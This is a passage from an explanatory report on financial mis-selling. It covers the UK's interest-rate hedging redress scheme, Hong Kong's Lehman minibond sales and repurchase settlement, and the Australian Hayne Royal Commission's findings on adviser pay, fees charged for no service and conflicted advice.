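The evidence on staff pay is weaker. In March 2012 the FSA asked the banks how profitable each product was and what targets and incentives their staff had. One supervisor told Swift they remembered "quite significant incentive schemes" and thought them a root cause of the mis-selling. A colleague saw some poor incentives but nothing as bad as in PPI. The FSA's factsheet is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary says rewards "could have exacerbated" the risk of poor selling, while its list of findings calls them a driver of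 it.

Swift found no sign that the FSA had assessed the pay schemes in detail. The FSA took no enforcement action against any bank or individual, and Swift thought it should have investigated the causes more thoroughly before deciding not to. In 2021 the FCA listed incentives among the root causes, alongside product design, product governance and sales controls. That is an experienced regulator's judgement, but nobody has published figures showing how much of the failure to inform customers was due to pay rather than the other three causes. One former salesman told Sky News that "the pressure to sell these products was immense". He had by then set up a business concerned with these products, so he was not a disinterested witness, though he had also taken his worries to the regulator.

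### From 5 per cent to 90 per cent

The FSA received its first substantial complaint in February 2010. Barclays then reviewed its own sales and reported that all but a handful complied with the rules. The FSA accepted this and made no assessment of its own for the next two years. By March 2012 newspapers, MPs and a campaign group called Bully-Banks were pressing it to act, but it still assumed that banks had mis-sold only about 5 per cent of hedges.

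The Financial Ombudsman Service had rejected around 95 per cent of complaints about interest-rate hedges, often because the paperwork was in order. Financial Services Authority staff read ten of the decisions and concluded that the Ombudsman Service had concentrated on the contracts and paid too little attention to the unequal position of the banks and the small firms.

In June 2012 Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and RBS, which together had made 90 per cent of the sales, agreed to review them. Five smaller sellers joined within weeks. The FSA first ran a pilot in which each bank re-examined between 10 and 50 sales, and found that more than 90 per cent of these had broken regulatory requirements.

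The pilot was small, and a breach does not prove that the customer lost money or would have refused the hedge. But the full review was much larger and ended with offers of redress in about 80 per cent of the sales examined, so an assumption of 5 per cent was wrong.

### The redress scheme

The FSA chose a voluntary agreement over a compulsory compensation scheme, which could have covered only losses for which a court would award damages and might have taken years. The agreement let the FSA judge sales against its general Principles as well, and go back to 2001 without arguments about time limits. Swift thought this was the right choice.

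Each bank decided its own cases, but an independent reviewer, appointed by the bank and acceptable to the regulator, had to approve every outcome. The main question was what the customer would have done if the bank had explained the risks. The scheme presumed that a customer would have refused any hedge whose break cost could exceed 7.5 per cent of the sum hedged (£75,000 on £1 million) if rates moved in a pessimistic but plausible way.

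In the two published cases, the redress depended on what the firm would otherwise have bought. The reviewer accepted that the firm with the structured collar would have bought no hedge, so it got back £100,000 of payments, £20,000 in interest at 8 per cent a year, and £800 in bank charges. The firm with the ten-year swap would still have bought a swap, but a shorter one. It got back £17,000, with £3,000 in interest and £200 in charges. The bank also cancelled the contract, so the firm no longer faced the £200,000 charge for leaving it early.

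By the end of September 2016 the banks had paid about £2.2 billion on around 14,000 accepted offers, or roughly £157,000 each, compared with about £2,000 for a typical mis-sold PPI policy. Swift judged the results fair overall for the firms within the scheme. However, he could not conclude that customers of different banks were treated consistently, and he criticised the FSA for giving customers no independent appeal.

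### Who counted as sophisticated

The banks examined 30,784 sales and excluded 10,577, about a third, because they classed the customers as "sophisticated". Under the first version of the test, a firm was sophisticated if it met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million, or more than 50 employees. A bank could also exclude a smaller firm by showing that the firm had understood the product. In January 2013 the FSA also excluded customers with more than £10 million of hedges, counting the hedges of a whole corporate group together.

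The FSA had first proposed that the banks review ordinary hedges sold to all customers in its most protected category, but it narrowed the scheme after some banks objected. Swift went through the documents and interviewed the staff involved, but found no explanation for the change. Bank employees remembered the regulator dictating terms in the talks, which makes so large a concession harder to understand.

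Swift concluded that the exclusion was wrong. The rulebook already had separate categories for experienced clients, and the excluded firms were not in them, so the banks had owed them the same duties as the firms in the scheme. Banks could also present evidence that a small firm was sophisticated, while larger firms had no chance to show that they were not. He also pointed out that expertise is irrelevant to some breaches. Understanding swaps does not help a finance director, for example, if the bank insists on one that lasts longer than the loan.

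The FCA replied that it had been reasonable to focus on the most vulnerable firms, many of them in difficulty, and to get money to them quickly. Some excluded customers were carrying out complex property or financial deals. The FCA accepted that the FSA had kept poor records and not been open enough, but argued that the banks might have signed nothing if the FSA had insisted on including everyone. Swift countered that the FSA had weakened its own bargaining position by doing so little to prepare for enforcement.

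The FCA decided on 30 September 2021 not to seek more redress, according to its *Response to Letter before Claim under the Pre-Action Protocol for Judicial Review* (2022). It had seen drafts of Swift's report, but he did not deliver the final version until November. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Fair Banking, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, challenged the decision in the High Court, and Mr Justice Freedman dismissed the claim in March 2025. He had to decide whether the FCA acted lawfully in 2021, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *High Court dismisses the All-Party Parliamentary Group's judicial review claim* (2025). That is a narrower question than whether the FSA drew the line in the right place in 2012. The judge noted that wrongdoing would be hard to prove after so much time, and that further action would be expensive with no assured result, according to Law360's *High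 Court of England and Wales upholds FCA's refusal* (2025).

### Why firms lost in court

Firms outside the scheme could complain to their bank. They could go to the Ombudsman Service only if they had fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, and it could award no more than £150,000. Everyone else had to sue, and most who did so lost.

The first obstacle was the right to sue. For most of the regulator's detailed selling rules, the law lets a "private person" claim damages when a bank breaks them. A company counts as a private person only if it did not suffer the loss in the course of business "of any kind", and judges read those words broadly. In *Bailey v Barclays* (2014), the High Court rejected such a claim from a company that had taken out a hedge with the loan for its own premises. Almost any company with a business loan would fail the same test.

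Firms therefore turned to the ordinary law of negligence. In their case against RBS, John Green and Paul Rowley argued that a bank's common-law duty of care should match the regulator's rules. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2013, holding that Parliament had already created a remedy for breaches of the rules and that the courts had no reason to add another for people it did not cover.

A firm could still win in court if it proved that the bank had given it bad advice. But the standard documents stated that the bank was not advising the customer, and that the customer understood the risks, was relying on its own judgement and would consult its own advisers. Under a doctrine called contractual estoppel, someone who agrees in a contract that something is true cannot later argue in an English court that it was false. So a firm that had signed generally could not rely on what the salesman had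 told it, even if he had given advice. The law requires clauses that exclude liability to be reasonable, but judges often held that these clauses defined the relationship from the start rather than excluding liability, so the requirement did not apply.

Crestsign, which had received the warning about "substantial" costs, lost partly because of such terms. The judge found that a bank which chooses to explain its products must do so fully and accurately, even when it is not an adviser. That finding might have helped later claimants, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal rejected the idea of a special intermediate duty. Crestsign settled with the bank on confidential terms before its appeal. Other firms lost because they sued too late or could not show that they would have acted differently if they had known more.

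No-advice clauses have limits. In *Parmar v Barclays* (2018), the High Court held that one of the regulator's rules prevents a bank from "creating an artificial basis for the relationship" when the reality is different. But that rule protects the duties in the regulator's rulebook, and most companies cannot sue over breaches of those duties.

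## Why did signed risk declarations not protect Hong Kong's minibond buyers?

British courts enforced forms in which small firms had declared that they understood their hedges and relied on their own judgement. Hong Kong's banks collected similar signed declarations from the public when they sold minibonds. Some of these buyers were retired, had little schooling and had only meant to renew a savings deposit.

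When Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, more than 43,700 people in Hong Kong held Lehman-related investments bought through retail banks for a total of over HK$20.23 billion. Minibonds made up about HK$11.2 billion of this, held by more than 33,000 investors. By December, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the banks, had received 19,699 complaints, according to the Legislative Council's *Executive Summary*.

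A subcommittee of Hong Kong's Legislative Council held 106 hearings between February 2009 and May 2011 and reported in 2012. Its 62 witnesses included managers and sales staff from six banks and some of the banks' customers. Three of the banks had sold minibonds and the other three had sold different Lehman products, so some of the evidence is not about minibonds. The members chose not to investigate individual sales, and did not set out to hear both the seller's and the customer's account of the same conversation.

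### How a minibond worked

A minibond was a credit-linked note, a debt that the issuer repays in full only if certain other borrowers stay solvent. Pacific International Finance, a company that existed solely for this purpose, issued more than 30 series between 2002 and 2008. They were called "mini" because investors could buy them in units of HK$40,000 or US$5,000.

Series 35, which went on sale in early 2008, paid 5.6 per cent a year for three years. At the time a six-month deposit paid no more than 1 per cent. On HK$400,000, the minibond brought in HK$22,400 a year and the deposit at most HK$4,000.

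The Legislative Council's *Lehman Brothers-related Minibonds and structured financial products sold in Hong Kong* explains that investors earned the extra income by, in effect, selling insurance against the failure of six to eight borrowers, mostly well-known listed companies. Series 35 covered seven borrowers, including the People's Republic of China. The issuer used the investors' money to buy other securities, which a trustee held for them as collateral. If any one of the borrowers failed, the collateral went to a Lehman company, which paid back only what the failed borrower's debts were then worth.

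This first-to-default rule made the losses much larger than most people would guess. If one of the seven borrowers fails and its debts trade at 30 per cent of face value, an investor with HK$400,000 in the note gets back HK$120,000 and loses HK$280,000. If she had lent the same money in equal parts to the seven borrowers, she would have lost HK$40,000. Adding more well-known borrowers also made the note riskier, although it may have made it look safer. If each borrower has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, a particular one has about a 1.5 per cent chance of failing within three years, but the chance that at least one of the seven fails is about 10 per cent.

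The investors also depended on Lehman, whatever happened to the seven borrowers. For most series, a Lehman company had agreed through swaps to exchange the income from the collateral for the payments due on the notes, and Lehman's parent company guaranteed its obligations. When the parent went bankrupt, the issuer could end the swaps, which meant selling the collateral and redeeming the notes early. Investors could claim only the sale proceeds, minus costs.

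The quality of the collateral therefore mattered a great deal, but buyers could not inspect it because the issuer bought it with their money after the sale. Up to Series 9, the collateral was Lehman's own debt. From Series 10 onwards, it was AAA-rated collateralised debt obligations, which are slices of large pools of loans and bonds.

### What the bank and its staff knew

Customers could find the facts in the prospectus, which for Series 35 came in two parts of 56 and 52 pages. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) had been pressing issuers to write more simply, and one of its directors testified that the share of prospectuses in plain language had risen from 44 per cent in 2005 to 100 per cent in 2008.

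Plain language did not help buyers when it drew their attention to the wrong risk. In the risk section for Series 35, the issuer stated that investors were exposed to the credit of the seven borrowers, then described how creditworthy they were. The Hong Kong Legislative Council thought this would easily lead a reader to believe that the seven were the main risk, since the issuer had not properly highlighted Lehman's part in the structure. The leaflet displayed the seven names prominently and put the risks in much smaller type. It also omitted the prospectus's warning that the notes were "not suitable for everyone".

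Some critics also blamed the name, since most people think of a bond as a fairly safe investment that pays regular interest. Martin Wheatley, the Commission's chief executive, replied that the name was not in itself misleading and that only about 1 per cent of the complaints his staff received had mentioned it. The complaint figure is a weak defence, because a customer who mistook a minibond for a small bond would probably complain that the salesman had called it safe.

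The banks graded products by risk so that staff could match them to customers. According to the Legislative Council's *Distribution of Lehman Brothers-related Minibonds and structured financial products by retail banks*, each bank devised its own scale, with between three and seven grades. DBS, whose group had arranged a similar series called Constellation notes, rated those notes low to medium risk, the second of its five grades. Another bank gave the same notes the highest of its four grades. A cautious saver could therefore buy notes from DBS that the other bank would have refused to sell them. DBS defended its grade with an expert opinion dated January 2010, more than a year after the notes had failed.

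Other banks besides DBS also graded credit-linked products of this kind as medium or low risk. The Monetary Authority surveyed 16 banks in the months before Series 35 went on sale, found that eight had done so, and advised them to change the grade to high.

A high grade did not protect buyers either. Bank of China (Hong Kong), which sold 43 per cent by value of the minibonds that banks distributed, approved Series 27 based on a four-page summary. The product team warned in the summary that the notes did not suit elderly or inexperienced investors, or anyone with a low or medium tolerance for risk, but left this warning out of the approval papers for some other series. About 15 per cent of the bank's minibond customers were 65 or over.

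The same bank trained its sales staff in workshops and made them pass a quiz before they could sell a new series. The Series 35 quiz had ten multiple-choice questions on topics such as the notes' term, the interest, the offer period and the credit ratings of the seven borrowers. None of the questions was about risk. The bank also used role-play, but staff could pass the quiz without knowing what would happen if a borrower or Lehman failed.

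Two banks used training material from Sun Hung Kai, the broker that co-ordinated the distribution. The material described minibonds as a product that the Commission had authorised, but the Commission had authorised only the documents for them. Several managers and sales staff showed the same misunderstanding when they testified. Some said the Commission had reviewed the product, and others said it had verified the accuracy of the marketing. A clerk who believed this could sincerely reassure a customer without being motivated by a bonus.

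The staff who testified could explain the structure and risks of minibonds, and one described the first-to-default rule correctly. But they testified after the collapse, when anyone who had sold the notes had good reason to learn how they worked.

### The risk questionnaire

Before selling to a customer, the bank had to have a risk profile of him no more than 12 months old. Staff drew it up from a questionnaire about his age, income, investment experience, appetite for risk and how long he could leave the money invested. The bank's system then assigned him a level of risk tolerance, and he could buy products rated up to that level.

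Sales staff told the Legislative Council that they had always drawn up a risk profile of each customer. Most of the customers who testified did not know that staff had done so. Some remembered a clerk calling the form a formality and filling it in without asking them the questions. One said the form was filled in after the sale. Several obtained copies after Lehman collapsed and found that staff had entered the wrong age, the wrong investment experience or the wrong figure for the loss they could accept.

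Even an accurate form could lead to the wrong assessment. One customer was about 40, with a steady job and fairly high net worth, and did not want any shares, bonds or funds. The bank assessed her as suitable for a Lehman note linked to share prices, and she bought one. Her finances could bear a loss, but she did not want to take the risk.

All six banks had extra rules for customers aged 65 or over, such as a further suitability check, a second qualified member of staff, or an invitation to bring a relative as a witness. The customers in that age group who testified said none of this had happened. One was a housewife with no formal education who had never bought a note of this kind. She told the clerk she was worried that the three-year term was much longer than that of her usual deposits, and then put nearly half her available money into Series 35.

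Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) added a questionnaire about the product itself, which customers had to answer before buying. For Series 35 it had 17 questions, and a customer who answered no to any of them could not proceed with the purchase. One of the bank's salesmen recalled a customer who pulled out when he learned from the questions that he could lose his capital. This is the only case in the evidence of a form changing a customer's mind, and it relies on the salesman's account.

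Most banks would sell a customer a product riskier than his profile allowed if he signed a declaration accepting the mismatch and, usually, a senior officer approved. One bank refused when the gap was more than two levels. At Standard Chartered, which sold other Lehman products rather than minibonds, about 11 per cent of the buyers were involved in mismatched transactions. Some of these sales may have been proper, since people are entitled to take more risk than a questionnaire suggests. But the figure would miss any sale that looked like a match in the records because a clerk had overstated the customer's appetite for risk.

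### Fifteen to thirty minutes

Many customers said that the staff member who handled their account had approached them, often when a deposit matured, and had compared the notes to a deposit with better interest. Some had been customers of the same bank for decades, one for 50 years, and most said they bought because they trusted it. Some thought their bank had issued the product, and one thought "Lehman Brothers" was the product's name.

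Two investors, one of whom had bought minibonds, said staff had told them that the companies were unlikely to fail and that, if one did, they would lose only a proportionate share. By that explanation, an investor would lose HK$40,000 when the true loss would be HK$280,000.

The customers said the whole transaction took about 15 to 30 minutes. One bank estimated 30 to 60 minutes and another about an hour, but no bank set a minimum. To finish the Series 35 prospectus in half an hour, a buyer who did nothing but read would have had to read more than three pages a minute. One woman signed her papers at a security counter in a shopping mall, where her account manager had met her and urged her to finish.

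The banks insisted that their staff had not recommended minibonds and had only given information to customers who showed an interest. One bank counted customers as having approached it on their own if a counter clerk had referred them to the sales staff. But Bank of China (Hong Kong) put up minibond posters in its branches, and account managers at some banks phoned earlier buyers when a new series came out. The subcommittee thought customers could reasonably believe their account manager had advised them to buy.

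### What the signature proved

At the end of the process, the six banks commonly had the buyer sign a declaration that he had gone through the risk profiling, read the offer documents, understood the risks and made his own decision without advice from the bank. One bank added a disclaimer beneath the declaration that gave no assurance that the information in the offer documents was accurate or complete.

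Some customers said they had no idea what they were signing, and two said that staff had asked them to sign blank forms. Customers had to sign the declaration to complete the purchase whether or not the clerk had explained the risks, so a signature did not show that the explanation had taken place. The clerk who collected the signature also had an interest in the sale.

The banks nevertheless treated the forms as evidence, first when checking their own staff. Bank of China (Hong Kong) posted independent checkers at every branch, and no transaction went through until they had inspected the risk questionnaire, the subscription form and the seller's own checklist. This was a serious control, but the checkers could not tell from the paperwork whether the seller had explained the product. Branch managers walked around and watched parts of conversations, but not usually a whole sale. None of the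 banks recorded face-to-face sales. The Monetary Authority began to require such recordings in 2009.

The signed forms also counted against customers who complained. Two witnesses said their banks had rejected their complaints because they had signed to confirm that they understood the risks. By October 2010 Bank of China (Hong Kong) had investigated 8,983 complaints and found no evidence of non-compliance in any of them. If the investigators relied mainly on the paperwork, they would probably have reached the same result whether or not staff had explained the risks.

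In three rounds of examinations between 2005 and 2007, the Monetary Authority reported no serious irregularities in how banks sold investments. Each of the six banks had received five complaints or fewer about Lehman products before the collapse. Interest had arrived on time, so customers who believed they held something like a deposit had no reason to think otherwise.

### Two accounts of the same business

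Bank staff told the subcommittee that they had followed procedures, but customers described sales in which hardly any of the steps had taken place. Both groups had a stake in the outcome, since the staff risked their careers and the customers had lost money. Customers who volunteer to testify after a loss are also unlikely to be typical buyers.

The Legislative Council's *Concluding observations and recommendations* did not adopt either account in full. The members found evidence that staff had not followed every procedure in every transaction, and that banks had sold the products to people who "could hardly be assessed as suitable". They reached the second conclusion by comparing the witnesses with the product, without having to decide who remembered a conversation correctly. A first-to-default note is a poor match for a retired person with no investment experience who lives on her savings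 and wants her capital safe, even if the clerk explained it perfectly.

They also held the investors partly responsible, writing that people should not sign documents they do not understand and that trust in a bank is no substitute for "healthy scepticism and vigilance". This criticism is fair to buyers who could have read the form but didn't, though it is harder to apply to the witnesses who could not read.

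Mis-selling was hard to prove in individual cases. The police received about 3,100 complaints, according to the Legislative Council's *The handling and resolution of Lehman Brothers-related complaints*, and prosecutors charged four bank employees. One pleaded guilty to forgery in a minibond sale and received a community service order. Prosecutors accused the other three of fraudulent or reckless misrepresentation, but courts acquitted two and the prosecution dropped its case against the third. The Monetary Authority suspended two sellers, for three and five months. These results do not show that the other sales were proper, because a criminal case depends on what a clerk said years earlier in an unrecorded conversation, and the only document is a form in which the customer agreed that everything was in order.

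### What the sellers earned

Banks received a fee of about 2 to 3 per cent of the purchase price for distributing minibonds and the Constellation notes, or HK$8,000 to HK$12,000 on a sale of HK$400,000. Another bank earned an average of 2.64 per cent on Lehman notes linked to shares, and described this as broadly comparable with what it earned on its other investment products.

Account managers earned a fixed salary plus variable pay that depended largely on the revenue they brought in. One told the Legislative Council that his incentives for a single quarter could reach five times his basic monthly salary, which would have been about five eighths of his income for that quarter. Another had earned no incentives in roughly a year because he never reached the required volume. In DBS's staff appraisals, sales counted for 50 per cent (60 per cent until 2006), control and compliance for 30 per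 cent, and customer service for 20 per cent. At RBS, sales counted for one quarter.

There is also considerable evidence that sales pressure was limited. No bank had a sales target or bonus specific to Lehman products. Some account managers said Lehman products made up 0.67 to 4.9 per cent of their monthly sales. None recalled being told to push them, and most knew of nobody who had lost a job or been penalised purely for missing a target. Some banks would pay incentives only to staff who had complied with the rules, and RBS cut incentives by 30 to 100 per cent for misconduct.

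The subcommittee concluded that it "could not be ruled out" that some staff had put sales before proper conduct. But it saw no sign that staff relied heavily on Lehman products to meet their targets, or that sales performance was the overriding factor in appraisals.

The lack of a Lehman bonus does not rule out pay as a motive, because an account manager with an overall revenue target gains from any sale that counts towards it, whether of minibonds or insurance. A customer with a matured deposit would be a tempting prospect for either product. However, banks also rewarded staff for deposits, and no witness gave figures showing how much more an account manager earned by moving the money into a note. The members also could not compare banks with different pay schemes to see which sold more notes to unsuitable people. Staff could be penalised for misconduct only if someone found it, and the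 checkers saw only the paperwork.

The evidence from Hong Kong therefore shows how the safeguards failed much more clearly than it shows why individual staff let them fail. Misleading training, a low risk grade or a belief that the regulator had approved the notes could each have led a clerk to sell them to the wrong person, and changing how clerks were paid would not have corrected any of these.

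### The repurchase agreements

Neither regulator had the power to order a bank to pay compensation. In July 2009 they reached a settlement with the 16 banks that had sold minibonds. Without admitting liability, the banks offered to buy the notes back for 60 per cent of the original investment, or 70 per cent if the customer was 65 or over, and customers could keep the interest they had received. The banks would pay more if the collateral raised enough (HKMA, 2009).

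| Share of collateral recovered | Customer under 65 gets back | Customer of 65 or over gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 5% | 65% | 70% |
| 10% to 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A customer under 65 who had invested HK$400,000 would receive HK$240,000 at once and, if the trustee recovered half the value of the collateral, another HK$40,000 later. Even then, she would be HK$120,000 short, not counting interest.

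In November 2008 lawyers for a Lehman company had claimed that the company should be paid from the collateral's proceeds before the investors. This had stalled an earlier plan to buy the notes back at market value. Under the settlement, each bank gave the trustee a sum equal to its commission on the outstanding notes, to help recover the collateral. A further agreement on the collateral followed in March 2011.

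The Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB) expected the scheme to help some 29,000 investors and said the vast majority of those who accepted could get back 70 per cent or more. Some customers recovered more outside the scheme. The SFC said agreements with two brokers, Sun Hung Kai and KGI, returned the whole investment to 329 clients. Standard Chartered later agreed to repay HK$1.489 billion on its Lehman products, about 95 per cent of what it had sold, according to International Adviser.

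In return, the Commission dropped its investigations into how the 16 banks had sold minibonds, and the Monetary Authority said it did not intend to take action against them over customers who accepted the offer. The regulators got money quickly for many customers but gave up the chance to establish what had happened in the branches, which makes the small number of disciplinary cases even less informative.

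The HKMA's *Questions and answers about Lehman Brothers Minibonds Repurchase Scheme by Distributing Banks* confirms that customers could qualify without having complained. They could also qualify whether or not they had signed a declaration. The banks had relied on the signed forms to reject individual complaints, but the forms did not exempt them from this settlement.

The agreement excluded professional investors, most companies and "experienced" investors, meaning anyone who had made five or more transactions in leveraged or structured products in the three years before first buying a minibond. A depositor whom a bank had already talked into five unsuitable notes therefore counted as experienced. The British regulator's similar exclusion of "sophisticated" firms is open to the same objection. Hong Kong's Legislative Council called the exclusion of experienced investors arbitrary and unfair,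 and noted that the law had no such category.

### Why the legislature kept disclosure

In October 2008, the financial commentary site Webb-site warned in *Lessons from Lehman Minibonds* that without reform the authorities might ban the sale of such products to the public. The subcommittee considered having the regulator approve or prohibit products, but rejected the idea. Its members thought this could stifle innovation, and that a note unsuitable for a pensioner may suit an investor who knows the market. They also feared that people would assume an approved product was safe, and that banks would take less care over who bought it.

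Evidence supports the last of these fears, since staff had already mistaken the Commission's authorisation of a document for approval of the product. But they made that mistake under the disclosure system, so keeping the system does not remove the danger.

Wheatley argued that a better law on documents could not have helped when a major investment bank failed. Such a law would not have kept Lehman solvent, but the complaint was mostly about who held the notes when Lehman failed. Buyers who understood the risk and could afford the loss would have had much less to complain about.

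The members therefore recommended that Hong Kong strengthen disclosure and add other protections. Issuers should name the type of customer a product was meant for, and regulators should consider reserving certain products for defined groups of investors. The members welcomed the short statement of key facts that banks have since had to provide, but wanted the Commission to test it on ordinary readers. They also proposed changing the rule on advice so that regulators would presume a bank had given advice whenever it gave a customer information about an investment, unless the bank could prove otherwise.

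## What did Australia's Hayne Royal Commission find about pay and duty?

Kenneth Hayne, the former judge who ran Australia's inquiry, concluded that in almost every case he examined, both individuals' pursuit of gain and the firm's pursuit of profit had driven the conduct. Hong Kong's legislators, by contrast, could not say how far pay had led bank staff to sell minibonds to the wrong people.

The government asked Hayne whether financial firms' conduct might have amounted to misconduct or fallen below community standards, and whether pay, culture or governance was to blame. The Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry received 10,323 submissions about past conduct, 61 per cent of them on banking and 9 per cent on financial advice. Three quarters of the people who wrote in had already complained about the matter, and 87 per cent of those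 were unhappy with the result.

The commission held seven rounds of public hearings between March and November 2018. They covered consumer lending, financial advice, small business, remote communities, superannuation (Australia's compulsory retirement savings), insurance and, finally, policy. Firstlinks, an investment newsletter, reports 68 sitting days and 130 witnesses. In his 2018 interim report, Hayne attributed one of the largest scandals to greed. His final report, in February 2019, made 76 recommendations and referred 24 cases to regulators.

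Hayne picked his case studies to illustrate kinds of conduct that complaints and his own investigations had already raised. They are good evidence of how misconduct happened, but the compensation totals and a regulator's review of client files are more useful for judging how common it was.

### From selling to advising

Financial advice in Australia grew out of life insurance, where salesmen worked for commission. Compulsory superannuation then gave working people savings to invest, and around 2000 each of the four big banks bought or partnered with a fund manager. Under this arrangement, called vertical integration, the same group could design an investment fund, put it on a list of approved products and employ the adviser who recommended it. By April 2018 Australia had 25,386 financial advisers, about 41 per cent more than in 2009.

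Heavy losses in the financial crisis prompted Parliament to change the law. Storm Financial, one of the firms that collapsed, had given clients near-identical advice and encouraged almost 90 per cent of them to borrow against their homes to buy shares. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, estimated that investors lost about A$830 million.

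The resulting reforms, called the Future of Financial Advice, became compulsory on 1 July 2013. The Royal Commission sets out their main parts.

- An adviser must act in the client's best interests, and must put those interests ahead of his own and his firm's.
- Firms and advisers may not accept conflicted remuneration. The law defines this as any benefit, in money or otherwise, that could reasonably be expected to influence the advice a retail client receives or the product an adviser recommends.
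- Advisers who charge an ongoing fee must send the client a yearly statement of fees and services, and must ask the client to renew the arrangement every two years.

The reforms had gaps. Advisers could prove they had met the best interests duty by following a list of steps, including a "reasonable investigation" of suitable products. Most advisers and firms thought choosing from the firm's approved list was enough. The ban on conflicted remuneration did not cover many commissions on life insurance, general insurance and consumer credit insurance, the Australian counterpart of PPI. It also exempted commissions on products that clients had bought before the reforms took effect.

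### Commission on old sales

Commissions that survived under this last exception are called grandfathered commissions. Many were trail commissions, which the product's provider pays the adviser every year as long as the client keeps the product.

Suppose a client put A$200,000 into a fund in 2010, and the fund pays her adviser 0.5 per cent a year, or A$1,000. In 2017 a cheaper fund appears that would suit her better. If she switches on his advice, he loses A$1,000 a year, and the ban prevents the new fund from paying him a commission to replace it. The exception therefore made old products worth more to advisers than new ones. He can keep the money without giving her bad advice, just by not contacting her.

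Such income still mattered years after the reforms. AMP, a large wealth manager, owned four advice businesses. In three of them, ongoing or trail commissions were the advisers' largest source of revenue in every year between 2008 and 2018 for which AMP had records. The figures do not separate grandfathered commissions from the life insurance commissions that were still lawful on new sales.

Defenders of the exception said that the industry needed time to adjust, that abolition might breach the constitution by taking property without fair compensation, and that it would disrupt the advice business. Hayne thought five years was long enough to adjust. He asked who would be acquiring any property, and noted that nobody had challenged the original ban on constitutional grounds. He dismissed the warnings of disruption because the people making them rarely said what they expected to happen. He also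 observed that the larger firms had begun phasing out the commissions only when they sensed that change was coming.

### Fees for advice that nobody gave

Many advisers made up for the lost commissions by charging clients an ongoing fee. The provider had paid trail commission for a past sale, so the adviser owed the client nothing further. Clients paid the ongoing fee themselves, and were supposed to get a service in return.

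AMP often charged clients for ongoing service that they did not receive. Between 2008 and 2017 it took in about A$1 billion in ongoing service fees, and by November 2018 it expected to pay back A$359.7 million, more than a third. One agreement AMP produced in evidence set the fee at 0.6 per cent of the client's investments, which would be A$1,800 a year on A$300,000. Across the industry, clients might get an annual review in return, or only the offer of one.

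AMP and its associated companies also promised to buy departing advisers' client lists at a multiple of the yearly income the lists produced. A client who paid but never heard from the adviser added as much to the sale price as one who received careful advice, and took up less of the adviser's time. Firms did nothing to stop advisers from taking on more clients than they could see in a year.

Clients were unlikely to notice, because the fee came out of their investment accounts and appeared as one line in a periodic statement. In some cases the firm's records showed that the client had no adviser, and the firm kept the money. In April 2018 the Commission heard that Count Financial, which belonged to Commonwealth Bank, had charged clients who were dead. National Australia Bank (NAB) then checked its accounts and reported the following month that it had done so too.

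AMP and the four big banks together expected to pay at least A$850 million in compensation. Andrew Thorburn, NAB's chief executive, blamed the fees on "professional negligence", and the chairman of the prudential regulator blamed old computer systems for much of the problem. Hayne rejected these explanations because of how much money was involved, how often it had happened and how many years it had gone on. When he pressed Thorburn on how the bank had got the money, Thorburn replied that "it wasn't intended to be ours but it became ours".

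Carelessness probably accounts for some of the charges, but the firms had systems for recording the fees they received and none for checking that advisers had done the work.

Individual sales pay explains less here than it does for PPI, because some clients had no adviser who could have gained, and the profit went to the firm. Banning commissions only changed the incentive from selling clients a product to leaving them alone while they kept paying the fee.

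Hayne thought some of this conduct might be criminal. Australian law makes dishonest conduct in a financial services business an offence, with a maximum of ten years in prison for an individual. He believed a jury could convict a firm that had knowingly charged dead clients, or had kept fees from clients who had no assigned adviser. In November 2018 he told ASIC that at least two firms, which he did not name publicly, might have committed the offence.

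### Advice that favoured the firm

In 2010 a whistleblower told ASIC about Commonwealth Financial Planning, Commonwealth Bank's advice arm. He alleged that some advisers were putting clients into high-risk products that made money for the business but did not suit the clients. They were also switching people's investments without permission and forging signatures. Thousands of clients, many retired or close to it, lost millions of dollars in the financial crisis.

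The bank paid more than A$20 million to the clients of two advisers. When the problem proved to be wider, ASIC had the firm review the advice of another 16 advisers. A later programme, open to anyone who had been a client between 2003 and 2012, offered a further A$37.6 million.

Forgery makes this an extreme case, and Jacqueline McDowall's experience was probably more typical of bad advice. She told the Commission that she and her husband had trusted their Westpac adviser because they thought he was a professional who was looking after them. His advice was poor, and he had also signed them up for an ongoing fee of A$3,000 a year, though Hayne wondered what it was for.

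ASIC's *Financial advice* (Report 562, 2018) examined whether advisers at AMP and the four big banks generally favoured their employers' products, which individual cases cannot show. ASIC compared the products on the approved lists of each group's two largest advice businesses with where clients' money went after they received advice, using data from the first three months of 2017.

| | Group's own products | Other firms' products |
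| --- | --- | --- |
| Products on the approved lists | 21% | 79% |
| Clients' money, all products | 68% | 32% |
| Platforms (accounts for holding several investments) | 91% | 9% |
| Superannuation and pensions | 69% | 31% |
| Insurance | 65% | 35% |
| Investments | 53% | 47% |

A gap between the top two rows does not by itself prove bad advice. Some clients like to keep everything with one institution, and advisers know their own firm's products best. ASIC said it did not expect the proportions to match. The firms' data was patchy, and the figures may count some money twice.

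ASIC therefore read client files as well. It picked the largest advice business in each group and looked at new clients whom advisers had told, in February 2015, to join the group's own superannuation platform. It assembled 40 files for each business from random selections, 200 in all. Its staff assessed half and an outside company assessed the rest using the same template, and their results were similar.

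In 75 per cent of the files, the adviser had not shown compliance with the best interests duty and related obligations. In 10 per cent of all the files, the client was likely to be significantly worse off because of higher fees or inferior insurance, with no benefit to justify them. The other 65 per cent were non-compliant without evident serious loss, but they contained no evidence that the advice would leave the client better off.

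In *ASIC report shows quality concerns still valid*, Wootton (2018) reports that the underlying numbers were 19 files that caused significant concern and 130 that fell short of the regulator's standard for record-keeping. The record-keeping label understates the problem with the 130, because advisers most often failed to show that they had properly looked into the client's existing products or based their advice on the client's circumstances. An adviser who had done this work had every reason to write it down, since the record was proof of having obeyed the law.

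Every file in the sample involved a recommendation of the group's own platform, so the review could not compare these clients with others whom advisers had sent elsewhere. An earlier ASIC review did make that comparison and found more non-compliant advice when the product was in-house. ASIC also found that advisers' practices had improved somewhat since 2013, so the reforms had probably helped.

### Selling to people who had not asked

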